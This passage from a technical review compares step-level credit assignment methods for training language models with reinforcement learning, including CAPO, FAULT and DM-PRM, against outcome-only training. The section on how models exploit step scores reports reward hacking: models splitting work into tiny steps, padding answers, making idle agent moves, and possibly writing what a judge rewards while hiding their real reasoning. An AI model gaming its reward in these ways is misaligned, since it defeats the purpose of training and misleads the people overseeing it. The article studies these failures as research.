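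The results give some evidence that correct prefixes are worth keeping. On 8 of 30 competition problems, all 32 original attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a correct prefix succeeded. However, 32 prefixes with 32 continuations each add about a thousand attempts per problem, and a thousand fresh attempts might have solved some of those problems too.

*CAPO* penalizes every wrong step and uses a much larger judge, with 70 or 72 billion parameters. The judge reads each trace four times, and a vote decides which steps are wrong. Each token starts with a credit of 2 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and the trainer subtracts 1 from each token in a wrong step. In the algebra attempt, line 4 gets 0 and line 5 gets −1 before the trainer normalizes the credit across the group.

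Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this raised the mathematics average by 0.6 to 3.5 points over the best competing method. These figures use the better of two voting rules for each model, which inflates them slightly. Using a judge only to grade the whole answer changed GRPO's average by at most 0.4 points, so having a judge was not enough to produce the gain. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the step judgments of a 72-billion-parameter model may be learning some mathematics from the larger model.

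### Self-diagnosis in agents

The gains are larger for agents. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on household tasks in a text-based simulator, simulated online shopping, and questions that require searching. After each run, the model lists its own errors, giving each one's type, step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards errors whose quotation does not match the step. The method then estimates how harmful each type of error is by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, and divides a limited penalty among the steps that contain errors.

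Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to write these diagnoses from examples by GPT-5.6 Sol. This preparation accounts for much of the improvement. For the 4-billion-parameter model on household tasks, GRPO alone reached 49.3%, GRPO after the preparation reached 71.6%, and FAULT reached 91.0%. A fair comparison therefore starts every method from the prepared model. The strongest such competitor was GiGPO, which compares runs that pass through the same state:

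| Task | Step limit | GRPO | GiGPO | FAULT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 30 | 71.6 | 80.6 | 91.0 |
| Shopping score | 15 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| Search questions | 4 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 43.8 |

FAULT's advantage shrinks as runs get shorter, and on search questions it did worse than both competitors. We would expect the advantage to shrink if locating the failing step helps, because a mistake in a four-step run is already close to the outcome. But the tasks also differ in other ways, and FAULT was trained with a more detailed reward on the shopping task than its competitors were.

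Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the penalties landed on the right steps. Another language model read 300 failed runs and marked the earliest step that, if corrected, would most likely have led to success. The researchers then ranked the steps in each run by penalty. A run scored 1 if the marked step ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on, allowing an error of one step. FAULT averaged 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random ranking 0.266. FAULT's largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 runs, and GiGPO's in 21.

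This is good evidence that two readers of the same run often agree on the failing step, but weaker evidence that the agent lost its chance of success there. When Shen and colleagues measured V in coding runs, language-model judges rarely picked the step where V fell most, and nobody has checked FAULT's penalties against V in this way.

#### A model that answers yes or no

The newest result comes from *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, December 1, 2026). Their method, DM-PRM, sends each run to a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and asks it whether each step made progress. DM-PRM then standardizes these probabilities and adds them to the usual advantage. It also gives the commercial model the run's outcome, so the answers partly reflect hindsight.

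With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, this raised GRPO's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on household tasks in familiar rooms, from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms, and from 59.1% to 72.2% on shopping tasks. It also improved two methods that already assigned different credit to different steps. Scoring cost under $20 per run on the household tasks and took less than 2% of the training time.

Fan and colleagues then replaced the model with a simple rule that rewarded every valid action unless it had no effect or repeated an earlier step. Partway through training, the agent's success rate was 11.4% with the rule, 37.1% with GRPO and 72.1% with DM-PRM. So giving steps different rewards is not enough to improve training. But the rule also changes what counts as a good step. Shuffling the model's own scores among the steps of each run would be a fairer test of whether location matters.

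### What else could explain the gains?

Only Samanta and colleagues trained with both chosen and random steps. The other studies have comparisons that rule out some explanations:

| Method | Who judges the steps | Average gain over GRPO | Closest control for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRPO | The model itself | Varies widely between tests | Restarting at a random step |
| InT | The model, with a reference solution | 3.0 points on held-out tests | Rewriting the whole solution |
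| VPPO | A 7B step scorer | 1.4–1.9 points | The same credit for the whole trace |
| CAPO | A 70B-class judge | 1.7–3.6 points in mathematics | A judge of the whole answer |
| FAULT | The model, taught by a stronger one | 19 points on household tasks | A penalty spread over the whole run |
| DM-PRM | A commercial model | 13–29 points | A handwritten rule |

FAULT's full method reached 91.0%, compared with 77.6% for its closest control. But the control also differed in the size of its penalties and had a failed calculation during training, and Zhu and colleagues say their comparisons are not matched controls.

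Groups in which every run fails or every run succeeds are another complication. In FAULT's household tasks, 95% of groups gave a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO. In DM-PRM's first round of training, every run failed in 9 of 16 household groups and 14 of 16 shopping groups. A method that gets a training signal from these groups could beat GRPO even if it located errors poorly.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) describes three models that had to work out prices from chains of equations, or answer "Unknown" when an equation was missing. Half the problems had no solution, and GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, for a score of 50%. When two of the models first practised on easier problems, with rewards for final answers only, they reached 94.1% and 97.1%. The smallest model stayed at 50%.

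Adding one correct trace to every group, without easier problems, gave 65.7%, 99.3% and 60.6%. Neither adding correct traces nor starting with easier problems identifies the failing step. A study that reports a gain from localization on very hard problems should therefore also try easier problems first. The choice of easier problems matters, since one of the two successful models failed to learn when the practice problems had eight unknown prices instead of five.

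### Advantages and values as step rewards

Even accurate step scores can do harm if the trainer uses them in the wrong way. Suppose a problem starts with a V of 0.5, and a good first step raises it to 0.9. The model can finish straight away, or restate its work for eight more steps while V stays at 0.9. At the end, V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards add up as follows:

| Attempt | Sum of values | Sum of advantages |
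|---|---|---|
| Good first step, then the right answer | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Good first step, eight restatements, then the right answer | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| Good first step, eight restatements, then a wrong answer | 8.1 | −0.5 |

Rewarding each step by its value gives the rambling failure more than four times as much total reward as the quick success. If steps are rewarded by advantage instead, each restatement gets zero reward because V does not change. An attempt's advantages always sum to its outcome minus the starting value, so their total ranks attempts at the same problem in the same order as the outcome does.

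The cancellation works even if the values are wrong. If we assign any number to each prefix and reward each step by the change in that number, the intermediate numbers cancel when we add up the rewards, leaving only the last number minus the first. If the last number is the true outcome, the model can't increase its total by passing through prefixes that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this way of rewarding steps potential-based reward shaping.

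Exact advantages also leave the average direction of the update unchanged. As the 800-trace example showed, outcome rewards already give each step its advantage on average, so supplying it directly helps by reducing noise. The guarantee weakens if the trainer credits each step only for its own estimated change, because errors in the estimates no longer cancel. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their credit is not the safe kind and can change which policy the agent ends up with.

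#### How models exploit step scores

Correctness scores do not cancel in this way, because each additional correct step can earn more. The first version of VPPO rewarded the entire correct prefix, and the model learned to split its work into many small steps. This moved text from the wrong step into smaller steps that the scorer accepted. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by not rewarding the last part of the prefix.

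*CAPO* reports that a heavy penalty for wrong steps made answers longer and raised the reward per token but lowered accuracy. The model learned to write long, simple, correct steps, which earned reward easily. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 29.4% accuracy with a penalty of 1 and 27.4% with a penalty of 5.

The agents in DM-PRM's rule experiment learned to look around, check their inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. The commercial model's scores also led the shopping agent to browse more and buy less at first, because an untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. An advantage would instead have compared each action with what the policy would do from the same page.

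FAULT has two safeguards. It keeps the total penalty for a run below the difference in reward between success and failure. It also does not reinforce the text of the diagnosis, so the model has no direct incentive to report fewer errors. Rewarding visible steps may change what those steps reveal, because a model could learn to write what the judge scores highly and omit the reasoning that determined its answer.

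### The case for training on outcomes alone

Training on outcome rewards, without step scores, has produced strong reasoning models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. Its traces also grew longer and began to include checking and backtracking, which nobody had rewarded directly.

DeepSeek's researchers had tried process reward models and set them aside for several reasons besides reward hacking. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Automated judgments of steps were not good enough, and having people judge them does not scale. Retraining a learned scorer to keep up with the policy also takes more computation and complicates training. The researchers still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

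Some of these objections have weakened since 2025. Step judges have improved, VPPO's scorer adds only about a tenth to the running time, and DM-PRM's scorer needs no training. The objection about reward hacking remains strong, since several of the successful methods had reward hacking problems that needed a specific fix.

It is also unclear whether the gains hold for larger models. The largest model trained in any of these comparisons had 14 billion parameters, and the two studies from late 2026 used models with 4 billion or fewer. A stronger model may benefit less, because it repairs more of its own errors and succeeds often enough for outcomes to be informative, or more, because it attempts longer tasks and can judge its own steps better.
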